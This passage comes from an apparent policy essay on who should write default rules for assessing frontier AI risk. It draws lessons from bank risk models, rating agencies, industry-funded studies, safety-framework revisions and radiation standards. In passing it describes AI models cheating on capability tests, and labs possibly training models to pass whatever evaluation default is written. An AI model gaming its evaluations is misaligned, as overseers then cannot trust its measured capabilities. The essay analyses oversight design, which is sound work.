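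The bias could have more innocent causes. For example, a bank might win business mainly from companies whose risk its model happened to underestimate. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but point to the interest rates as evidence that banks knew their estimates were too low. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. The banks couldn't alter an approved model without permission, and their estimates for existing borrowers did not suddenly drop. The bias appeared mostly in new loans, probably because staff left out unfavourable subjective information, such as doubts about a company's managers.

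An AI developer has similar room for judgement. It decides how hard to push a model in a test and which runs count as cheating, so its results could come out too low even under a strict written default.

Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank could gain from low risk estimates. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains that banks have an incentive to minimise their risk estimates when those estimates determine their capital requirements. It introduced an "output floor", which prevents a bank's own models from bringing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the supervisors' standard method. If the standard method gives €100 million and the bank's models give €60 million, the bank must use €72.5 million.

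The Committee also took away the most flexible models for loans to banks and very large companies, and banned all internal models for shares. One of its reasons was that nobody can reliably model assets that rarely default. That reason applies even more strongly to AI catastrophes, which have no past cases to model.

### Rating agencies paid by the firms they rate

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. In the years between, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

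Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's ratings with Moody's. S&P's ratings were lower while investors paid for them, but after S&P began charging bond issuers, they rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, because it could expect larger fees or the borrower was weaker. If S&P had become more optimistic about the economy, its ratings would probably have risen more broadly.

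Higher ratings could still have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. One plausible reason is that a paying client shares more information. Outside evaluators of AI face the same trade-off, because a close relationship with a lab gives them both access and a reason to keep the lab happy.

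The evidence from the years before the 2008 financial crisis is worse for the agencies. Banks were then bundling loans and bonds into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and selling them in slices, the safest of which carried the top rating, AAA. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, found that the AAA slices of 916 CDOs were on average 12.1% larger than a leading agency's own model implied. They could not explain these adjustments to the model's results by the factors that might have justified them, and the CDOs with the smallest AAA slices under the model got the largest adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

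The agency's model worked as a default, and by this account it was more accurate than the ratings the agency gave. The problems arose when the agency departed from the model. Firms likewise had the most influence over the EPA's chemical assessments when the EPA departed from its defaults.

Competition between rating agencies also pushed ratings upwards. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of CDO ratings by Moody's and S&P, tested whether banks picked the more generous agency. If they had, AAA slices rated by both agencies should have defaulted less often than those rated by one, but they defaulted more often. Each agency tended to raise its ratings when its competitor made more lenient assumptions. California's licensed AI verifiers could become more lenient in the same way, even if no developer ever switched verifiers. Developers' own rules already allow something similar where they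 let a company relax its safeguards because a rival's are weaker.

### Industry money in health research

Bisphenol A is a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. In 2005 Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted 115 published animal studies of low doses. Of the 104 with government funding, 94 reported a significant effect. None of the 11 with industry funding did. If industry-funded studies had the same roughly 10% chance of finding no significant effect as government-funded ones, eleven such results in a row would be nearly impossible.

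This pattern could arise without anyone inventing data. Vom Saal and Hughes noted that several studies that found no effect had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A mimics. Using an insensitive rat is like testing an AI model with poor prompts, because both can miss a real effect.

The comparison has weaknesses. Vom Saal had made his name by finding low-dose effects, so he had an interest too. Academic journals also favour positive results, and a significant effect isn't necessarily a harmful one. The US government later ran a large study. Its main part followed standard regulatory methods and found few effects, while some of the university laboratories that worked on the same animals reported more. Differences in method, rather than payment, therefore probably explain some of the gap between industry and academic findings. Regulators still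 disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration considers current exposure safe, whereas Europe's food safety authority cut its tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000 in 2023.

A 1998 study by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero comes closer to the question, because it looked at people drawing conclusions from much the same evidence. They collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. The reviews' quality, topic, year of publication and peer-review status did not explain the difference.

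Tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm, in which case the money didn't change anyone's mind. This hardly matters when choosing a panel, because a financial tie predicts a scientist's conclusion either way.

### Would anyone notice a lenient AI default?

Banks' default estimates could eventually be compared with actual defaults. The quarter of German loans with the lowest estimates contained about 59,500 observations. The banks' figures implied around 36 defaults, but there were about 315. The gap was visible in the combined data, but supervisors missed it, partly because they checked one model at a time and could not see the interest rates.

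A lenient default about AI catastrophe might never meet the facts in this way. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model causes a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is

(1 − 0.0001)^10 ≈ 99.9% if the developer is right, and (1 − 0.001)^10 ≈ 99.0% if it is wrong.

After ten years without an incident, the public would have almost no evidence about which risk figure was correct. The German banks underestimated risk most where supervisors were least likely to catch it, so the temptation to underestimate could well be stronger for AI than it was for bank loans.

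A model's capabilities are much easier to check. If a company declares that its model can't break into a corporate network and an outside team later gets it to do so, everyone can see that the company's estimate was too low. The German data contain a hint that such checks work. Behn and colleagues found less underreporting for companies that also had an external credit rating, which gave supervisors something to compare with. Only 0.1% of the companies had one, so the evidence is thin.

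Another check, suggested by the interest rates, is a lab's commercial behaviour, which may show that the lab knows more about a model's abilities than it discloses in its safety report. If a company tells investors that a model does the work of its researchers but tells regulators that the model is far below the threshold for automating research, a sensible default would hold it to the higher claim. Employees may also know more than the lab discloses. According to CalMatters, the experts advising California's governor want to extend protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees.

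Unlike a bank, which had no reason to exaggerate the risk of its loans, an AI company can gain from a reputation for powerful models, and a leading lab may welcome strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A company is therefore less tempted to understate risk when it assesses a model's abilities than when it assesses its safeguards, because it has little to gain by admitting that the safeguards are weak.

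### What each author stands to gain

Developers have the most obvious interest in lenient defaults, but they also have the best evidence in their favour. OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied costly safeguards to models they had not shown to be dangerous. The German banks were too cautious only when it cost them nothing, so the cases that matter are ones where caution was expensive. The clearest example is OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, which limited the company's own work on the model for weeks.

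That refutes the claim that commercial interest always wins, but it is much weaker evidence about how often it wins, because outsiders can count the precautionary ratings that companies announce but not the cases where staff had doubts about a model and the company did nothing. The German banks' estimates were all in a central register, including the ones that embarrassed them. A fair test of developers would need something similar, such as a record made before each launch that lists every threshold staff could not rule out and what the company did about it.

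Concern for reputation may explain some of the caution. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes critics' argument that payment by issuers distorts ratings to the extent that concern for reputation and fear of penalties fail to deter the agencies. A lab that wrongly cleared a dangerous model could badly damage its reputation, but only if the mistake became public. Concern for reputation therefore discourages errors that outsiders can detect, but does little to prevent a lenient estimate of the risk of a rare catastrophe.

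An industry body has these interests too, and may also favour large members over small ones. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study applied to use their own models, because the system was expensive. Those banks then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest. An AI standard could give big labs a similar advantage if it let them use their own elaborate tests and made everyone else follow a stricter default rule.

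Governments want the AI industry on their territory, even though they don't sell models themselves. Bank regulation shows how that kind of interest can affect a rule most governments support. Britain postponed its version of the 2017 reforms to January 2027 to get clarity about American plans, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework* reports that the European Commission has been consulting on temporary relief where other jurisdictions have departed from the agreed market-risk rules. In March 2026, American agencies proposed abolishing banks' own models for credit risk, a stricter position than the international standard, but they also proposed rejecting the output floor for market risk (Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*).

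A national AI regulator will hear the same argument, that a strict default will drive labs abroad. The conflict is worse when one body both promotes and regulates an industry, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did for nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. CAISI has a similar double role, since its official mission covers innovation as well as standards. Political control of agencies (Section 4) adds to this problem but is separate, because even an agency free of such control might want its national industry to succeed.

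Members of standards committees usually still work for the companies their standards will affect. ISO's rule that they act as independent experts does not change who pays them. The passive-smoking reviews suggest that scientific panels should also worry about their members' industry ties, including ties the members believe don't influence them.

Outside evaluators may not be neutral. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors face "soft pressure" because they want the labs "to continue to work with us". METR charges no fees, so it risks losing access rather than income. It has still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, which suggests that it can resist the pressure. But a harsh finding is easier to notice than a softened sentence or a case where the evaluator gave a lab the benefit of the doubt.

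Evaluators can be biased towards alarm as well. Many safety nonprofits depend on donors who worry about AI, and a group that kept finding nothing alarming might struggle to raise money. The labs are entitled to point this out, just as the chemical industry was entitled to point out vom Saal's interest.

### Remedies

The usual remedy for an industry body is a board with a majority of public members, as at FINRA. A Council on Foreign Relations article warns that such majorities can suffer from "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest of their own. A narrow majority is vulnerable to this. Suppose a board has seven public members and six from industry, the industry members vote together, and each public member has a 10% chance of siding with them on a given rule. The chance that industry gets its way is

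1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%.

With ten public members and five from industry, industry would need three public votes, and its chance of getting them would fall to about 7%. This calculation assumes that public members decide independently, which is optimistic if several of them used to work for the same lab. Even so, a two-thirds public majority and a ban on recent industry employment would be much safer than a public majority of one.

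Replacing fees with levies addresses the problem that Jiang and colleagues found at S&P, whose ratings rose most where it could expect larger fees. Under a levy, the law fixes what each lab pays, perhaps according to the computing power it uses, and an evaluator earns the same whatever it finds. The surcharge that California's advisers have proposed wouldn't replace the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. It would be added to them, and the money would go to a public cloud-computing project.

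Levies alone are not enough to keep an author's interests from influencing the defaults. Germany's financial supervisor has long relied on levies from the firms it oversees, yet it approved the models that underestimated risk. METR's problem does not come from fees.

Having the state assign evaluators deals with METR's problem more directly, because a lab could not drop an evaluator it disliked. The US Senate voted for a similar scheme for rating agencies in 2010, but Congress replaced it with a study, and the SEC never adopted it. The best evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly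 assigned auditors to about half of the plants, paid these auditors a flat fee from a central pool, and had other people re-measure a sample of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much random assignment would have achieved without the flat fee and the repeat measurements. All three would be possible for AI. Repeat measurements would be easier than in Gujarat, because a second team could rerun a sample of each evaluator's tests on the same model, whereas a chimney's emissions change between visits. However, a state scheme would struggle to find enough evaluators, because only a few organisations can test a frontier model well, while Gujarat had many auditors to choose from. A random draw among three evaluators would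 soon send the same one back to the same lab.

Changing who writes the defaults also leaves developers' incentives in place. Behn and colleagues expect that models written by supervisors would have less downward bias, but doubt that this would solve the problem, since banks would adapt their behaviour to the new models. Labs could likewise train their AI models to do well under whatever default an independent panel wrote.

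An output floor would help with that, because it limits what a lab can gain by any method. Suppose a regulator's standard rule was to discard runs in which a model cheated, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 71 hours. A developer could count the cheating as failure and argue for 11.3 hours, but with a floor of 72.5% it would have to report at least

0.725 × 71 ≈ 51.5 hours,

which is above the invented threshold of 50 hours. The floor is only as good as the standard rule beneath it, though, and 71 hours is itself a shaky estimate.

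## How quickly can each author revise a default?

A default rule also has to stay current, and the candidate authors revise their documents at very different speeds. Anthropic revised its frontier safety framework eight times in less than three years, while the EPA took more than 18 years to replace its cancer guidelines.

### The revision records

The last column of the table converts each gap into doublings of METR's 50% time horizon. It assumes one doubling every four months.

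| Document | Dates | Gap | Doublings in that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023; October 2024; March and May 2025; February, April (twice), May and July 2026 | 4.2 months on average | 1 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Late 2023; 15 April 2025 | 16 months, then nearly 20 with apparently no new version | 4, then 5 |
| EU Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | Apparently no revision in 17 months | 4 |
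| EU compute presumption | In force since 1 August 2024 | Apparently no change in 28 months | 7 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | ISO reviews a standard at least every five years | Up to 15 |
| European standards for the AI Act | The Commission asked for them in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025 | Over 40 months, on a target of late 2026 | 10 |
| International AI Safety Report | January 2025; February 2026; short updates in October and November 2025 | 12 months | 3 |
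| EPA cancer guidelines | 24 September 1986; 29 March 2005 | 18.5 years | 55 |

Anthropic's dates come from the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI introduced its framework in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI planned a third version, but OpenAI does not seem to have published it by early December.

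CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for the European standards and moved their target to late 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies had no standards to follow, and the delay became law in 2026. The Commission can change the compute threshold faster. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a change, and either can extend that to six.

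The EPA revised its guidelines slightly faster in practice than it did formally. Its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1986) stayed formally in force until 2005, but the agency proposed a replacement in 1996 and told its staff in 2001 to use a 1999 draft in the meantime.

An independent panel that writes defaults can be almost as slow. The IPCC published its guidelines for counting greenhouse gases in 2006 and refined them in 2019, adding separate fertiliser figures for wet and dry climates. An industry body has no record of revising defaults yet. Hassabis's quarterly updates would keep each version within one doubling. But if a regulator took 240 days to approve an update, as the SEC can with FINRA's rules, two doublings would pass before approval.

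### How far AI moves between revisions

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over *m* months by a factor of

2^(m/d).

ISO's committees choose among schedules of 18, 24 and 36 months for developing a new standard. If *d* is four months, a 24-month cycle spans six doublings, or 64-fold growth, and a 36-month cycle spans nine, or 512-fold growth.

METR estimates the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. If horizons kept doubling every four months, the leading models would reach 768 hours (about 19 working weeks) two years later and 6,144 hours (roughly three years of full-time work) after three years. A committee that started a 36-month standard with Opus 4.6 in mind would publish it when the leading models were very different.

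The four-month figure comes from several 2026 estimates. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 4.2 months for the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives "roughly every four months", and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives 4 to 4.5 months. These estimates probably rely on much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

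The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's January 2026 table lists 196 days for the period since 2019 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Over 24 months, the first gives 13-fold growth and the second nearly 300-fold. The newest values are also the least certain. METR cut some recent estimates by up to 20% in March, and it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks.

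The horizon mostly covers software tasks with a clear way to score them. It does not measure biological knowledge, persuasion or the quality of safeguards, so a model that can do tasks 64 times longer isn't 64 times more dangerous.

Some defaults would also age far more slowly than the models. A rule that a cheating run counts as a failure would mean the same thing in 2028 as it does now, while a threshold of 50 hours or 10^25 operations starts going out of date as soon as it is set. Quick revision matters most for rules that contain numbers or name particular tests.

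### What developers have done with their speed

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has to publish the new version "prior to or on" the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

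The table classifies each developer revision by whether it made the rules stricter or looser.

| Revision | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for speeding up AI research | Crossing the autonomy threshold now leads to more testing instead of automatic safeguards |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
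| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Security for the ASL-3 level no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, with outside review | Dropped the unilateral pledge to pause |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing substantial | Ruled out the stricter of two readings of the AI research threshold |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Nothing |
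| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Little, apart from changes to how it updates its risk reports | Probably raised the bar for novel weapons |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Must disclose when it redacts a risk report | Fewer employees see the full reports, and a steady pace of progress no longer counts as acceleration |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | More detail on what counts as adequate safeguards | May release models rated "High" if it adds safeguards |

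Only version 3.2 clearly made a framework stricter without also relaxing something. Three of Anthropic's revisions relaxed a provision shortly before the company released a model that the provision would have covered.

Claude Opus 4 is the best example, because it was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. It came out on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 and about seven weeks after version 2.1. Under the old text, Anthropic would have had to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders or hold the model back. Anthropic argued that the main weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak makes more likely than a theft does. The argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests the approaching launch at least prompted the change. The third case is the weapons threshold that Anthropic rewrote two weeks before its finding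 on Claude Mythos 5.

The timing of a revision is only weak evidence of a bad motive, though. If a company launches a model every two months, a revision made at a random time will come about a month before the next launch on average. A revision just before a launch can also be innocent, because people often notice what is wrong with a rule only when they have to apply it.

The July 2026 change to the AI research threshold shows why it is useful to check what happens after a revision. Anthropic decided that steady overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the change, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. If the revision was meant to avoid the threshold, it failed, since *Derived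 from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold.

OpenAI's 2025 revision looks less serious in practice than in headlines. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. OpenAI launched o3 the day after the revision but rated it below "High", so the old rule would probably have allowed the launch too. Three months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High". The old rule scored models after safeguards, though, so OpenAI might still have argued that the remaining risk was medium.

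Developers have also tightened their practice quickly when doing so took more computing power or delayed their models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made closer monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By November it was training frontier models with no live internet access and requiring a safety review before each new stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also raised the standard its next model must meet before training and delayed that training by at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model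 to January*.

No legislature could have acted that fast. But a company can drop a practice as quickly as it adopted it, and when one company relaxes a practice, others can follow. GovAI worried that other developers would use Anthropic's version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Revision could stay mostly fast if stricter changes took effect at once and looser ones applied only to models whose training starts after publication. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to judge Opus 4 by the older security standard. The drawback is that a mistaken default would apply to one more model.

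### A rule that was too rigid

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, tried to settle everything at once in the general cancer policy it proposed in 1977, which included the strict conditions for disregarding benign tumours described in Section 1. Participants in the hearings disputed almost every component, and OSHA adopted the policy in 1980 as a binding regulation several hundred pages long. The staff wanted to save time and to keep the agency's approach the same when its leaders changed, so they left little room for exceptions.

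OSHA's 1980 cancer policy allowed estimates of how risk varies with dose only for deciding which chemicals to deal with first. That same year, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about benzene that OSHA must find a risk significant before regulating it, which is hard to do without estimating the size of the risk. OSHA amended the policy in 1981, withdrew the amendments, and by 1982 was reconsidering the whole policy. According to the National Academies, OSHA had not based any published cancer assessment on it. The regulation had still not been repealed decades later.

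A change of government in 1981 probably did as much damage as the rigid text. But the EPA's first cancer guidelines, from 1976, survived better partly because they covered less than a page and were not a regulation. The drawback is that they also constrained the EPA much less.

### How a slow author can keep up

In recommendations published by National Academies Press, the Red Book committee proposed that agencies adopt defaults as established procedures instead of regulations. It argued that agencies could then adopt and amend the defaults more easily and would still be bound by them.

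An agency can't save time by skipping public comment. In 1978, the Consumer Product Safety Commission published cancer guidelines that had no regulatory force. A court threw them out because the public had no chance to comment, and the agency never used them.

Expiry dates force a decision about whether to keep a rule. ISO already uses them for its Publicly Available Specifications, which are quicker to produce and less formal than full standards. These last three years, can be renewed once, and must then become full standards or be withdrawn. For AI, a default that expired after 12 months could fall at most three doublings behind, or 8-fold. But a lab could gain by delaying renewal until the rule lapsed, so an expired default should be replaced by a stricter one, such as treating a threshold as reached whenever the top of the confidence interval is above it.

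Scheduled reviews are a gentler way to prompt revision. The EU's Code of Practice has signatories reassess their own frameworks at least every 12 months. METR found that all twelve developer frameworks it studied included some provision for updates, but a review is useful only if it ends in a decision. Anthropic sets target dates for its safety goals and archives the ones it completes or changes. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company finished a project to find jailbreaks, which had a target date of 1 January 2027. A public body could publish the same kind of record for its defaults.

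Emergency amendments suit problems that appear in the week of a launch. OSHA can issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately, but must replace it with a permanent one within six months. Courts have blocked several of these standards, which makes the power less useful. The Red Book committee also accepted emergency action, provided the agency promptly sent its risk assessment to independent scientists afterwards. An AI regulator that discovered a new kind of cheating could issue a temporary default and let a panel confirm or reject it within a few months.

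A default lasts longest when it specifies a method instead of a number or a named test. In 1962 Congress told the FDA to prescribe the laboratory tests for checking that meat contained no residue of cancer-causing animal drugs. Chemistry improved so fast that the approved tests soon became obsolete. In the early 1970s, chemists using newer tests that the FDA had not yet approved found residues of the hormone diethylstilbestrol in beef liver. In 1973 the FDA therefore proposed accepting any test that could detect residues posing a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million. It used this approach for years before formally adopting it in 1987.

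A method has to be precise enough for two assessors to get the same answer. Anthropic's original policy required testers to use 1% of a model's training compute when eliciting its capabilities. The company replaced that with a requirement to match the likely efforts of real attackers. The new requirement will not go out of date, but it leaves Anthropic to decide what it means. A better version would be "the margin is the largest elicitation gap found in the last 20 models tested". AISI would recalculate the figure every quarter, and the text could stay the same for years.

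A rule can also look ahead. Anthropic's AI research threshold counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. In its filing, Anthropic explained that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, the model itself had not met the threshold. Anthropic based its determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

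An author who revises once a year could build the expected growth into the threshold. Suppose extra safeguards should apply at the invented 50-hour mark. To cover 12 months of growth, the author would set the trigger at

50 / 2^(12/4) = 6.25 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours on METR's strictest scoring, would already exceed that trigger. With a 24-month revision cycle, the trigger would fall to about 47 minutes and apply to models from years ago. An author who revises slowly can therefore stay cautious only by requiring safeguards for many models that do not yet need them.

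An outside author would also have to forecast from public trends. Anthropic did not let METR publish its forecasts for future models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

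## Is choosing a default a scientific judgment or a policy choice?

An author could be expert, disinterested and quick, and still not be the right one to choose a default. If the choice is a scientific judgment, the best scientists should make it, and a public vote would be of little use. If it is a policy choice, scientists have no more right to make it than anyone else it affects, and somebody the public can remove from office should decide. Most defaults involve some of each, so the practical problem is to separate the scientific part from the policy part.

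### Choosing which error to risk

Suppose assessors test 100 models, 10 of which really are above a dangerous threshold. The table gives invented results for three rules they might use when a score is uncertain.

| Rule for uncertain scores | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | Harmless models restricted, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as above the threshold | 1 | 30 |
| Go by the best estimate | 4 | 5 |
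| Go by the best estimate from a noisier test | 4 | 20 |

The noisier test misses as many dangerous models as the better one and raises four times as many false alarms. A scientist can reject it without any view on how much risk society should accept. Choosing between the other two rules is harder. The strict rule catches three more dangerous models but restricts 25 more harmless ones. If M is the harm from missing a dangerous model and F is the cost of restricting a harmless one, the strict rule is better when

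3M > 25F, or M > 8.3F.

Scientists can estimate the numbers in the table and help estimate how many people an attack might kill, but they cannot determine by experiment how many delayed products are worth one avoided attack.

Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner's 1953 article *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* gave the classic argument. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we would want far more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He concluded that scientists make ethical judgments in doing science.

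Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 18% has to accept that the evidence supports 18% and not 40%, so the same problem arises in choosing the probability. AI testing suggests Rudner was right. Anyone giving a probability that GPT-5.6 Sol could do a 50-hour task would first have had to decide how to count its cheating.

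In 1960 Isaac Levi argued that people who join a science commit themselves to its shared standards of inference. Those standards fix how cautious to be, so scientists don't have to weigh the consequences in each case. This is close to an argument for having defaults. It explains how an assessor can avoid value judgments, but somebody still has to choose the level of caution the standards set.

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research. One of her examples was a study of rats fed dioxin. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about which showed tumours, and a later review sponsored by the paper industry counted fewer tumours than the original study. A pathologist has to choose how to classify a borderline slide, as METR did with Sol's cheating runs.

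Douglas argued that values may influence how much evidence is enough but may never substitute for evidence. On this view, an AI default may count doubtful runs against a model because a missed danger would be worse than a false alarm, but an assessor may not count them in the model's favour to meet a launch date.

Her critics worry about whose values these would be. Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists who let their own values shape their findings take decisions away from the public. He thought they could avoid this by hedging, for example by giving a range wide enough to be beyond reasonable doubt. The International AI Safety Report does roughly this, and it works well for a report. But hedging cannot produce a default, and Betz would presumably leave the choice of default to officials.

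Both camps can therefore accept that officials should choose how cautious a default is, but they disagree about whether the numbers scientists give officials are free of values. Rudner and Douglas, who say they are not, have the stronger argument for AI, because testers make so many small choices before they produce a number. Scientists can address this fairly easily by listing those choices next to the number and saying how much each one changed it, as METR did when it published three figures for Sol.

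### The disagreement inside the Red Book committee

The Red Book committee considered the same problem in 1983. Its members did not fully agree, but they accepted a general policy about caution as long as officials adopted it in advance and labelled it as policy.

A footnote in the recommendations from National Academies Press records a disagreement among committee members over how far their proposed expert board should go when scientists disagreed. Some wanted to encourage the board to name the option it thought had the most scientific support, as long as it made clear that this was its members' informed judgment and that scientists in general did not agree. Others thought that naming a favourite would imply certainty where none existed, and that scientists would end up "improperly recommending policy on the basis of their subjective judgments".

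The members who wanted a recommendation had a good practical point. An agency choosing among three options would like to know which one the experts favour, and if the board doesn't say, the agency will ask somebody else, perhaps a firm with a product to sell. The other side could reply that an official who picks anything other than the experts' favourite will have to defend that choice in court and in the press, so the board's favourite would tend to become the rule, whatever the board called it.

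The idea of inductive risk helps explain why the best-supported option and the best default can differ. In the table above, a board might think the best estimate is the most accurate way to read a score, and an official could agree but still adopt the strict rule because missing a danger would be so harmful. If the board says only "we recommend option two", readers cannot tell whether it means the most accurate option or the wisest one.

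A board could avoid most of this by reporting separately how strongly its members believe in each option and how many errors of each kind the option is likely to produce. The first would be given in numbers, for example that 11 of 15 members think discarding cheating runs gives a truer picture than counting them as failures. The committee asked for something like the second when it said the board should define the consequences of alternative policies for handling uncertainty. Separate reporting probably wouldn't have satisfied every member, since a vote of 11 to 4 is also a kind of recommendation.

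### Radiation and the linear no-threshold rule

Radiation protection has the best-known default of this kind, and since May 2025 a president has been trying to change it. The linear no-threshold rule (LNT) takes the extra risk of cancer to rise in direct proportion to the dose, starting from zero. Half the dose carries half the risk, and no dose is completely safe. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, puts the risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert, a unit of dose. American rules let a licensed facility expose a member of the public to at most 100 millirem a year, which is a thousandth of a sievert. LNT therefore puts the risk from one year at that limit at

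0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so this increase is extremely hard to see. A common rule of thumb for comparing two equal groups puts the number of people needed in each at 16 × p(1 − p) / δ², where p is the ordinary rate and δ is the increase. Here that is

16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.00005² ≈ 1 billion people.

At 10 rem, a dose 100 times higher, the same formula gives about 100,000 people, roughly the size of the main study of atomic-bomb survivors. The evidence becomes thin around that dose.

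Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) summarises an Idaho National Laboratory report that found studies had generally not demonstrated significant harm below 10 rem at low dose rates. The report also argued that cells repair small amounts of damage, and recommended raising the public dose limit fivefold. The repair argument is a real reason to doubt the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. The absence of significant results is much weaker evidence, because most studies of low doses would find nothing significant whether or not LNT was true.

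Scientific bodies recommended LNT as a cautious assumption. In 1977 the ICRP called it one of the simplifying assumptions needed for radiation protection and warned that the real risk at low doses might be lower. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, largely followed the ICRP when it rewrote its rules in 1991. According to its latest account, the NRC adopted LNT "as a policy matter" because nobody had convincing evidence of a safe threshold. Its regulations had relied on LNT since the late 1950s.

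The ICRP also recommended cutting the limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2, but the NRC kept it at 5. The NRC had chosen that limit so that a radiation worker's risk of dying from the job was roughly the same as in other industries. Choosing to match those risks is a judgment about fairness, which radiation specialists have no particular authority to make.

In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon LNT, partly on the theory that small doses of radiation are good for people. The NRC's *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021) rejected them, noting that the National Academy of Sciences, the ICRP, the U.S. National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements and the International Atomic Energy Agency all supported continuing to use LNT. The agency also explained that it used the rule only as a basis for regulation, not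 to assess the actual risk of low doses.

### What happened after the executive order

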